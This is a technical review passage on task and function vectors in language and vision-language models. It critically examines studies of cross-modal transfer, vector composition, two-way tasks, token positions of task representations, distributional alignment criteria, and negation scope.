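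Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, tested demonstrations directly in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The models had to find the odd one out among shapes shown in a picture or described in a sentence, and only the demonstrations showed whether colour or shape mattered. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 88.4% correctly in text and 63.6% with images. The gap was much smaller for the 32B version, which scored 80.5% in text and 76.1% with images.

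In the middle layers, the answers in the image demonstrations attended to the correct object in their pictures, even when the model answered the query wrongly. The last token attended to those answers and objects only in later layers. Wang and Li conclude that the model infers the task from the images but doesn't reliably apply it to the query. They tried to correct this by making the last token attend to the relevant objects, but accuracy on this task improved by at most 1.1 points, which gives little support to their explanation.

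The Idefics2 results also suggest that trouble applying the task isn't a general explanation. Inserting a task vector forces the model to apply whatever task information the vector contains. If applying the task were the only problem, inserting image vectors should have helped. Instead, it lowered accuracy on pictures from 0.43 to 0.31, so the image vectors seem to be incomplete. Neither study of newer models transferred a task vector between text and images, so neither shows how well the original result holds up in those models.

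The evidence for speech concerns attention heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn text into speech after hearing some examples. Removing the most important induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it before, completely eliminated the models' ability to learn from the examples. The same kind of head matters for in-context learning in text, but this doesn't show that a vector from text would work on speech. A spoken country name, such as "Greece", would be a useful query for testing that, because it has no text tokens but is easier to recognize than a flag, since it contains the country's name.

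## Adding vectors to make new tasks

A vector that works on French words or on pictures could still be an indivisible signal for one task. If it has separable parts, such as "take the last item" and "give its capital", adding and subtracting vectors should produce tasks that no prompt demonstrated. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) discuss a related property in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. Systematicity means, for example, that a reader who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". They stress that correct answers alone don't establish systematicity, because a model can handle new combinations using memorised fragments. Adding vectors is a more direct test because it recombines the representations themselves.

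The experiments in this section combine vectors from different tasks, whereas the earlier sums and averages combined demonstration and instruction vectors for the same task.

### The capital of the last item

Todd and colleagues used queries that are lists, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). From these they calculated a vector for the capital of the last item (Paris):

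$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

In an invented example, the first number in each vector encodes the position (1 for first, −1 for last) and the second encodes the operation (0 for copying, 2 for capitals):

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 2) - (1, 0) = (-1, 2)$$

Without the subtraction, the sum would be (0, 2), which no longer specifies a position. The subtraction also leaves only one copy of anything common to all three vectors, such as a trace of the template.

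Real vectors may not divide so neatly. Suppose the vector for position $i$ and operation $j$ is $c + s_i + t_j + e_{ij}$, where $c$ is common to all list tasks, $s_i$ depends on the position, $t_j$ depends on the operation, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the combination. The composed vector then differs from the true one by

$$e_{\text{last,copy}} + e_{\text{first,capital}} - e_{\text{first,copy}} - e_{\text{last,capital}}$$

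The construction works if this remainder is small, or if later layers ignore it.

Todd and colleagues built vectors for eight tasks in this way and added them to zero-shot prompts. They compared the accuracy of each with that of a vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, and with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained ten such demonstrations. These accuracies include queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations, which their main results exclude.

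| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | GPT-J: extracted vector | GPT-J: composed vector | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: extracted vector | Llama 2 70B: composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
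| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| First letter as a capital | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector beat ten demonstrations on capitals, first letters and companies. It did far worse on past tenses and plurals, and almost completely failed on antonyms and French.

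Adding the vectors didn't cause most of these failures, since the extracted vectors also did badly on the same tasks. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector's accuracy always matched the extracted vector's or exceeded it by at most 0.08. Both vectors failed on French, although the model scored 0.84 with demonstrations. These results are what we would expect if the remainder hardly matters in this model.

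Composition fails more clearly in Llama 2 13B. For capitals, accuracy was 0.86 with demonstrations, 0.73 with the extracted vector and 0.37 with the composed one. Composition also lowered accuracy from 0.26 to 0.17 for antonyms and from 0.32 to 0.12 for French. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent paper on similar sums of model parameters, describes function vectors as recombining by simple analogies to trigger the right procedures for new tasks. That description fits Llama 2 70B better than the smaller models.

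On capitals in GPT-J, the composed vector scored 0.60, compared with 0.15 for the extracted one. The combined task may be hard for GPT-J to infer from demonstrations but feasible once a vector specifies it. However, all eight composed tasks use the last item in the list, which is also the closest to the answer. A vector that carried only "capital of" might produce "Paris" because France is the nearest country. The results tables don't include scores on these lists for the three original vectors or for an ordinary country-to-capital vector.

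Composing in the other direction would be a harder test, because a vector for the capital of the first item has to make the model skip four nearer countries. Sorting the errors would also help show which part failed. "Rome" would mean that the vector made the model select the wrong item, and "France" that the model selected the right one but didn't convert it to its capital. Even a clean success would only show that the parts are separable, because the difference between the first-capital and first-copy vectors could still encode "a city in" instead of "capital of".

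### Selecting an item and transforming it

Todd and colleagues suggest that adding vectors may work because selecting a word from the prompt and transforming it are separate parts of a task. One mechanism could find the word while another changes it, and a single vector could trigger both. This doesn't explain why only some sums fail, since all eight tasks combine a selection with a transformation.

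There is evidence that models use particular attention heads to select items from a list. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. An attention head compares a vector at the current token, called the query state, with vectors at earlier tokens to determine how much weight each token gets. The researchers copied the query states of 79 heads from a prompt about fruit into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in another list. The model then favoured the fruit in the new list 86.3% of the time. When they blocked these heads' attention to the list, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads.

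With 79 function-vector heads in place of these filter heads, the copying worked only 0.2% of the time. So the heads that select items seem to differ from those that carry function vectors, as Todd and colleagues' suggestion would predict. But this test replaces query states, not the head outputs that make up function vectors. Those outputs could still determine which items a filter head in a later layer selects. One could test this by adding the last-copy vector and checking whether attention moves to the last item.

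Filter heads also select by meaning and are largely insensitive to position, whereas the list tasks depend on positions such as "first" and "last". For questions that combine meaning and position, such as "What is the last animal in this list?", the query states worked well within the same task but transferred poorly to others. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the category may be entangled with the rest of the task in these prompts. That would make "animal" and "last" hard to separate by subtraction.

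Adding the query states for the categories "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select an item that belonged to either category, with a success rate of 65%. Addition here worked as an "or", which differs from performing one operation after another.

### Antonyms in another language

Composition usually means performing two operations in sequence, such as turning "bogus" into "authentic" and then into the Spanish "auténtico". A plain sum of two vectors is an imperfect way to specify a sequence, because $u + v = v + u$. For example, adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1,418, but doubling first gives 1,408. The sum of an "add 10" vector and a "double" vector is the same either way, so it can't reliably produce both answers. Antonyms and translation largely avoid this problem, since their order makes little difference to the result.

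Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, tested such sums in Llama-3-8B. Instead of extracting a vector for each task, they trained one on ten examples to make the correct answer as likely as possible when the vector was added to the last token's activations in layer 4. They then compared the sum of two such vectors with a vector trained on the combined task. They also used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was acceptable, because many words have several synonyms or antonyms.

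| Combined task | Sum, exact match | Retrained, exact match | Sum, accepted by GPT-4 | Retrained, accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 0.324 | 0.551 | 0.731 | 0.896 |
| German antonym | 0.237 | 0.546 | 0.312 | 0.724 |
| French synonym | 0.644 | 0.768 | 0.852 | 0.937 |
| German synonym | 0.601 | 0.780 | 0.901 | 0.984 |

The synonym results are weak evidence of composition. A direct French translation of a word will often pass as a French synonym, so the translation vector alone could produce most of the correct answers. The synonym vector scored only 0.349 on exact match in English, and it would be odd for adding a second step to raise accuracy to 0.644.

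Antonyms are a better test because translation alone gives the wrong meaning. The separate vectors scored 0.514 for antonyms and 0.795 for French. If the two steps succeeded independently, the combination would score about 0.514 × 0.795 = 0.41, not far above the observed 0.324. The same calculation for German gives 0.32, compared with an observed 0.237. The summed vectors seem to retain much of both tasks, although the French result varied by 0.14 between runs.

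The prompting baselines in this study are suspiciously low. Ten demonstrations gave an exact-match score of 0.000 for antonyms, while Hendel and colleagues had reported 80% for an older Llama model, so the prompts or the scoring may have been unusual. Because of the training, the sums show that the model can respond to two added signals, but not that it produces separable signals when it reads demonstrations.

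A correct answer to a combined task doesn't prove that the model performed both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*) gave Llama 3 3B ten demonstrations of each of 18 combined tasks, without inserting any vectors. Where the model could do every step separately, it still failed the combined task in 20 to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On four of these tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the 1B model to 39% in the 405B model.

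When the 3B model succeeded, decoding its layers revealed an intermediate step for some tasks but not others. For Spanish antonyms, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish word. For the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, and the model seemed to go directly from the film to the year. Researchers could apply the same decoding to the composed vectors of Todd and colleagues. If "France" appears in the middle layers before "Paris", the model probably selects the country first, then finds its capital. If "France" doesn't appear, the result would be inconclusive, because a model can use information that decoding misses.

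### Function vectors for visual relations

Some visual relations, such as "above" and "to the right of", are easier to combine. Fu and colleagues extracted function vectors for such relations from two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (ICML 2026).

Each demonstration consists of a picture, the name of one object in it and the name of a second object. The prompt never names the relation, so the model has to infer from four demonstrations that, for instance, the second object is always above the first. The researchers used two sets of images:

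- **Synthetic pictures.** Each has a reference object near the centre, one object on each of its four sides, and a sixth object farther away. The researchers used 4,000 pictures to extract vectors for above, below, left and right, and kept others for training and testing.
- **Photographs from GQA, a dataset with labelled objects and relations.** These cover seven spatial relations in 4,226 images and five relations between an agent and an object, such as "riding" and "holding", in 1,413 images.

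To find the relevant attention heads, they corrupted the prompts by making each of the four demonstrations show a different relation. They then patched heads one at a time, as Todd and colleagues did, but chose a separate set of ten heads for each relation. Adding the resulting vectors to zero-shot prompts improved accuracy on both sets of images.

They also fine-tuned the vectors. Starting from an extracted vector, they adjusted its numbers to make the correct answers more likely on separate training examples, without changing the model. The results below are for synthetic pictures with ten objects that had not appeared during extraction or training:

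| Model | Demonstrations in prompt | Extracted vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The extracted vectors perform hardly better than the demonstrations, and both perform poorly. Each picture contains five objects besides the reference object, so naming one of the five at random would be correct 20% of the time. OpenFlamingo scores below that in every column, and Qwen3-VL with an extracted vector scores barely above it. The researchers had checked that both models could name the objects when each was shown alone, so the low scores probably come from the task or the crowded picture.

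Fine-tuning the vector makes a large difference in Qwen3-VL. The 72.2% result shows that adding one vector can make the model find, for example, the object above another, even when both objects are new. But the 1,000 training examples may have supplied much of the information in that vector. Fine-tuning a random vector instead would show how much the extracted vector contributes.

Fine-tuned vectors also did best on photographs. Four demonstrations in the prompt helped OpenFlamingo much more on photographs, where it scored 19.0% for spatial relations and 41.1% for relations such as "riding", than on synthetic pictures, where it scored less than 10%. Vectors extracted from the synthetic pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs, which suggests that the vectors don't depend on the style of the image.

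### Diagonals as weighted sums

Fu and colleagues then tested four diagonal relations for which they had no vectors: above left, above right, below left and below right. Each problem is an analogy in which a source picture shows two objects in one of these relations, and the model has to find the object in a target picture that has the same relation to a new reference object.

Suppose the source pair is a cup and a lamp above and to the right of it. The researchers ask the model about the cup four times, each time adding a different relation vector $v_t$, and record the probability of "lamp". These probabilities determine the weights:

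$$w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}, \qquad v_{\text{composite}} = \sum_t w_t\, v_t$$

Here $x_1$ is the cup and $y_1$ is the lamp. Dividing invented probabilities of 0.30 for above, 0.20 for right, 0.06 for below and 0.04 for left by their total of 0.60 gives weights of 0.50, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.07. The researchers add this mixture to the demonstration-free run on the target picture.

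On 1,000 analogies, the composite vectors scored 16.8% in OpenFlamingo and 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 8.1% and 28.7% for four demonstrations in the prompt. The paper doesn't specify whether the composites use extracted or fine-tuned vectors. Fine-tuned vectors seem more likely, because the Qwen3-VL score is nearly double what extracted vectors achieved in that model on the four basic relations with new objects. If so, the result is little evidence of what the model encodes when it processes demonstrations.

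The comparison with demonstrations also favors the composites, because they draw on thousands of pictures while the prompts use only four. If the diagonal pictures also contain five objects to choose from, OpenFlamingo's 16.8% is still below the 20% expected from naming one of them at random.

OpenFlamingo's relation vectors are also nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96. If they have equal lengths, an even mixture of above and right has a cosine of 0.96 with an even mixture of below and left, although these are opposite directions in the picture. Much of OpenFlamingo's improvement could therefore come from a shared signal to name another object. Qwen3-VL's vectors are more distinct, and the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.27. An equal mixture of all four vectors would measure the effect of the shared signal, since it contains no information about direction.

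Better controls might still not show that the model composes relations. An object to the upper right is partly above and partly to the right, so a diagonal may simply be a blend of two positions. A single relation could also be enough for a fairly high score. If each target picture has one object in each diagonal direction, a perfect "above" vector would narrow the choice to two objects, and guessing between them would score 50%, more than the composite achieved. With the 72.2% accuracy of the fine-tuned vectors, the same strategy would score about 36%. Qwen3-VL scored higher, at 45.1%, so the second relation probably helps, but confirming this would require testing the single vectors on these analogies.

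A task that depends on an intermediate object would distinguish blending from composition. To identify what is to the left of the object above the cup, the model must first find the object above the cup. A weighted sum of "left" and "above" contains nothing that would make the model find that object first, and would tend to favour whatever is to the upper left of the cup.

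## Tasks that a single vector cannot carry

Some vectors fail even when nothing about the language, format or modality has changed. In Llama 2 70B, the vector for translating the last item of a list into French mostly failed, although the model could do the task with demonstrations. Nadaf's vectors for spelling words backwards barely worked even in their own template. Such a failure can have three causes:

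- The model can't do the task, so there is nothing for a vector to trigger.
- The extracted vector is poor. Another vector would work, but the method took this one from the wrong place, or inserted it at the wrong layer or strength.
- No single vector could suffice. Whatever numbers it contained, one vector at one token and layer could not make the rest of the model perform the task.

Accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt is enough to check the first cause. The other two are harder to tell apart, because one bad vector doesn't prove that all vectors would be bad. Searching for a better vector sometimes resolves this. Fu and colleagues' spatial vectors for Qwen3-VL were weak when extracted but became effective after fine-tuning, so a single vector could carry much of that task and the problem was the extracted one. Proving that no vector could work requires an argument that covers every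 possible vector.

### A vector as one blended demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers such an argument for its simplified linear model, which has only attention layers and learns a single kind of problem. Each prompt contains inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i = Wx_i$, with a new random matrix $W$ every time, and the model has to predict the output for a new query $q$. Up to a constant factor, the best solution with one layer is

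$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot q)$$

The model compares the query with the input of each demonstration and adds up the outputs in proportion to the similarity.

When the prompts also contain arrows, the task vector can form at an arrow as a weighted mixture of the demonstrations:

$$x_v = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_v = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Inserted into a prompt without demonstrations, this mixture acts as the only one, so the prediction becomes

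$$\hat{y} = y_v\,(x_v \cdot q)$$

The matrix that turns $q$ into $\hat{y}$ is now $y_v x_v^\top$, which has rank one, so the output is always a multiple of $y_v$, whatever the query. The paper's conjecture is that task vectors in real language models also act as a single blended demonstration. Wang and colleagues found that a task vector is close to a weighted sum of one-demonstration vectors. This fits the idea of blending but doesn't test whether the vector acts as a single demonstration.

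The limit is easiest to see in a task that runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter. In an invented example, "a" is (1, 0) and "A" is (0, 1), and the two demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". With both in the prompt, the query "a" has a similarity of 1 with the first input and 0 with the second, so the output is (0, 1), which is correct. Blending the two demonstrations into one with equal weights gives $x_v = y_v = (½, ½)$. The prediction is then (¼, ¼) for either query, which is equally close to "a" and "A", because the blend no longer records which input goes with which output.

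No choice of weights can repair this. Any rank-one matrix has the form $W = p\,r^\top$, so that $Wx = p\,(r \cdot x)$. Suppose that it sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, and that neither is zero. Since $x = Wy = p\,(r \cdot y)$, $x$ is a multiple of $p$. The matrix only rescales multiples of $p$, by the factor $s = r \cdot p$, and therefore

$$y = Wx = s\,x, \qquad x = Wy = s^2 x \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; s = \pm 1$$

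So $y$ must equal $x$ or $-x$. For any other pair, a rank-one map can't go both ways.

### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

To test this in a real model, the researchers combined familiar tasks with their inverses. A two-way prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for which the correct answer is "d". They used ten demonstrations per prompt, replaced the hidden state at the last arrow as Hendel and colleagues had done, and reported results for the best layer. The last column, calculated from the one-way results, shows the accuracy expected if a vector produced the right kind of change in a random direction.

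| Pair | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Two-way, demonstrations | Two-way, vector | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
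| Present and past participle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Most one-way vectors work well, but the two-way vectors do about as well as choosing a direction at random. In the first task, the vector usually produces the right letter but does not reliably produce the right case.

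The past-tense row is weaker evidence than the others. When the model sees demonstrations, it clearly performs the two-way task for letter case, "-ing" forms, plurals and Italian, but not for the past tense. Llama's past-tense scores with demonstrations were 0.98 and 0.99 in the two separate directions but only 0.52 on the two-way task, where choosing between the directions at random would give 0.49. Since the model fails at this task even with demonstrations, a vector can't be expected to carry it.

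Copying letters and giving antonyms were exceptions. Their two-way accuracy with the vector was 0.98 and 0.73, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 with demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* matches these tasks to the two cases that the proof allows, copying to $y = x$ and antonyms to $y = -x$. But the proof concerns a single pair. A rank-one map could copy all 26 letters only if their vectors all lay on one line, and it could reverse every adjective only if the vectors for "hot", "tall" and "happy" did too. A simpler explanation is that these tasks don't require a choice of direction. "Give the opposite" is the right instruction for both "hot" and "cold", whereas "give the capital letter" is right for only half of the letters.

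The rank-one limit would also rule out the one-way tasks. If every output is a multiple of $y_v$, the model can't answer "A" to "a" and "B" to "b", yet the real vector scored 0.91. Llama must therefore use something the linear model lacks, probably knowledge of the alphabet from its training and the feedforward blocks that help to apply it. In principle, this could also let one vector handle a two-way task. If a later layer had learned to change the case of any letter whenever a certain signal is present, the vector would only have to supply that signal. The proof gives a reason to expect trouble with two-way tasks, but it doesn't show that no vector could carry them in Llama.

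The failure may even come from the extraction, because each vector is taken from a prompt that ends in its own query. If that query is "d", the hidden state at the last arrow may already contain "give the capital letter" instead of "switch the case". Inserting that state after "E" would then produce the wrong case. If the source and target queries come from random sides of the mapping, this would happen about half the time, which gives the same accuracy as the blended demonstration. Sorting the results by whether the two queries come from the same side would distinguish the explanations. If the extraction is responsible, the vector should do well when the sides match and badly when they don't.

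### What the linear model leaves out

The researchers acknowledge that their analysis covers simplified models and synthetic tasks, and doesn't fully account for normalisation, multiple attention heads or interactions across layers. In their model, every arrow can also draw on the whole prompt, so each contributes equally to the prediction. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the last arrow can draw on all the demonstrations. That is why Hendel and colleagues could override a whole prompt by replacing one token's hidden state.

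A simulation seems to support the conjecture that a vector equals one demonstration, because the two performed about equally well in the trained linear models. But the researchers tested only matrices $W$ of rank one, so the result doesn't cover more complex maps. In Llama-13B, vectors from ten demonstrations did much better than one real demonstration on grammatical tasks (85.2% against 56.2%) and somewhat better on two-way tasks (50.7% against 44.8%). This doesn't refute the conjecture, since a blend of ten demonstrations could be a better example than any one of them, but it makes "one demonstration" a loose description.

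Several vectors might work better than one. In prompts with a few demonstrations, the researchers replaced the hidden state at each arrow with a separately extracted vector. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow and 72.5% with one at all five arrows. With one to four demonstrations, the extra vectors added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. These prompts still contained real demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that a set of vectors could carry a two-way task without them.

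### Where in the prompt a usable vector exists

All these vectors come from the last token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether other tokens would work as well. They used three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests in three Qwen3 models. In their template, a demonstration reads "Q: true A: false", with a line break before the "A". They copied the hidden states at the "Q", the first colon, the line break, the "A" and the second colon. They then used each one to replace the state at the same token of a zero-shot prompt, at whichever layer worked best.

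Only the vector at the second colon, right before the answer, reliably made the model perform the task. With vectors at the other tokens, accuracy was close to zero for most of the 14 simple tasks. Some exceptions probably arose because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input, as when the task is to repeat the first word of a list.

The other tokens did contain information about the task. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated from a single hidden state. After one complete example, the classifiers were almost always right at each of these tokens, compared with 7% for random guessing. Differences in vocabulary could explain part of this accuracy, since only one task involves countries, but accuracy stayed high for nine list tasks that use the same words.

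So a hidden state can identify a task without being able to make the model perform it. The result depends partly on where the researchers inserted the state. When they inserted it at the second colon instead of the first, it partly restored the task in zero-shot prompts. A failed insertion at one token is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks the information the model needs to perform the task.

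Whether a vector replaces the hidden state or is added to it also matters. When Li and colleagues added function vectors to the hidden state, they saw the same general pattern in Qwen3, but the vectors did not induce tasks in Gemma 3 at all. Replacement worked in the same Gemma models, so the method caused the failure. Li and colleagues suspect that the vectors were too small for Gemma's hidden states, which grow from layer to layer. Scaling each vector to the hidden state, as Laiyk and colleagues did in an earlier Gemma model, could test this.

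### Counting and other resistant tasks

For 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma, the vectors improved as the number of examples grew to 32, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours or the fruits among three words ("snake, gold, indigo → two"). More examples made the models better at counting, but in all three model sizes the vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with those examples in the prompt.

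Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which a single hidden state may not capture. Replacing the hidden state might also erase something that earlier layers had computed about the three words. Erasure can't fully explain the failure, though, because adding function vectors, which erases nothing, didn't solve the problem in Qwen3 either.

Qwen3 had trouble with the same counting tasks, and also with translating English into French and choosing the first of five words. Other researchers have made vectors work for the latter two tasks in other models. Resistance to transfer therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so a list of resistant tasks based on one model family would be partly wrong for another.

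### Longer answers and several tasks at once

Most experiments with task vectors use tasks with one-word answers. Li and colleagues also tried tasks with several outputs: finding three antonyms in a row, reversing a list, or performing a different operation on each item. In one mixed task, the correct output for "opponent, iDisk" is "ally, Apple", the antonym of the first item and the maker of the second.

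A vector from the last colon sometimes kept working through a long answer, especially when the model had to repeat one operation or rearrange a list. In other tasks, its effect faded after the first output. This was clearest in the mixed tasks, where the vector induced the first operation and little of the rest. The same happened on items that the model got entirely right when given eight examples, so the model could do these tasks.

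The researchers then looked for the later operations at the commas between the answers. They copied the hidden state at a comma in a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it at the matching comma while the model generated a zero-shot answer. The output right after the comma was correct in 30 to 46% of cases for Gemma 3, depending on the model's size, and 20 to 29% for Qwen3. Later outputs were correct in less than 2% of cases. The model apparently forms the signal for each operation just before performing it.

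A vector taken from the colon and inserted at the same commas almost never produced the right output (at most 0.4%). This is expected if the vector carries the first operation, because the model would then try to give the antonym of "iDisk" as its second answer. Counting how often the model attempts the first operation on the second item would show whether the vector still works at the comma or has no effect there.

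These results make it doubtful that a mixed task is stored whole in one place where a method could extract it. They may also help explain why translation vectors carried over only partly to whole sentences, although a sentence doesn't divide into independent operations as neatly as these lists do. Li and colleagues note that their conclusions depend on interventions at one token and one layer, and that wider interventions might recover more.

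### Judging a vector by its match with in-context learning

Accuracy records whether a vector led to the right answer, but not whether it had the same effect as the demonstrations. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose to measure that effect directly. For a query $x$, they compare the model's probabilities with the demonstrations $Z$ in the prompt to its probabilities with the vector $v$ instead:

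$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x, v)\big)\Big]$$

Kwon and colleagues calculate this divergence over the possible labels of a classification task, such as "positive" and "negative", without needing the correct answers.

In an invented example, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 with demonstrations and 0.6 with the vector. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities are instead 0.55 and 0.45, the answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.02. Divergence and accuracy can therefore give conflicting results on a single query.

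Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of extracting vectors, including those of Hendel and Todd, on four classification datasets in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with 20 random sets of demonstrations. Over many queries, lower divergence generally went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value. This is partly inevitable, because the models were usually right when they had demonstrations, so imitating their answers usually gives correct ones.

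The criterion also penalises a vector that improves on its demonstrations, as vectors from written pairs did on pictures in Idefics2.

Kwon and colleagues next designed a method to reduce the divergence. They ran 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations and recorded the final hidden states. Then they used regression to find a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two states from the state without demonstrations, $h(x)$:

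$$v(x) = W\,h(x)$$

These are the average accuracies over eight classification datasets:

| Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, no vector | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Hidden-state task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Regression method | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 30 demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The regression method comes closest to matching the demonstrations, but it doesn't use one vector per task. It computes a new vector for every query using a matrix, which in Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 17 million numbers, compared with 4,096 in a single vector.

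Another test seems to show that this flexibility is necessary. When one constant vector replaced the matrix, average accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was 55.7%, lower than with no vector. Accuracy was 75.2% with the matrix and 77.7% with a small neural network. The divergence fell from 0.694 to 0.147 with the matrix and 0.132 with the network.

However, the method adds its vectors after the last layer, where a constant can do very little. The model calculates its scores from the final hidden state by multiplying it by an output matrix $U$, and

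$$U(h + c) = Uh + Uc$$

The term $Uc$ does not depend on the query, so a constant vector $c$ added at the last layer can only make the same labels more likely for every query. When a constant vector is inserted in the middle of the model, later layers can still combine it with the query. The hidden-state vector was inserted there and reached 70.8%. The constant vector's poor result shows that adding one at the last layer works badly, but it is little evidence about whether a single vector could suffice at other layers.

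Reproducing what a model does with demonstrations also reproduces its mistakes. When Kwon and colleagues extracted the information from Qwen-2.5-72B and applied it to the 7B model, average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%. But accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2% on a dataset of question types, where the larger model did worse than the smaller one even with demonstrations.

The choice of reference matters most when testing transfer. If an antonym vector comes from English prompts and the target is French, comparing it with English demonstrations would favor an English answer, so French demonstrations would be a better reference. Kwon and colleagues kept the task and format the same throughout their experiments, so a low divergence there is not evidence of abstraction.

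### Negated sentences

Yanaka and Yamamoto tried function vectors on a problem that depends on the structure of a sentence. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects, is "call customer service often". They took sentences from online reviews, each with one negation word, and gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten demonstrations of finding either the word or its scope. For scope, they marked the negation word in the sentence and tried four answer formats. This table compares the models' accuracy with demonstrations to that of a simple rule:

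| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (everything from the negation word on) |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (same rule) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (last word of the sentence) |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% (same rule as for copying) |

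They extracted function vectors and hidden-state vectors from the demonstrations and inserted them into zero-shot prompts. They left out the 0-or-1 format and tested only sentences that the model had solved with ten demonstrations. Accuracy at finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. Accuracy for scope was between 0 and 50%, and the hidden-state vectors generally did better than the function vectors.

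Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that the models form a usable vector for finding the negation word but have more difficulty with scope. The claim about the negation word is doubtful. Both models did slightly worse than they would have by always answering "not", so "not" may well have been the answer to most of the sentences they solved. If so, a vector that only made "not" more likely would score highly. The hidden-state vectors also worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer to its original prompt, which would usually be "not" as well. Testing the vectors only on sentences with "no" or "n't" would show whether they do more than make "not" more likely.

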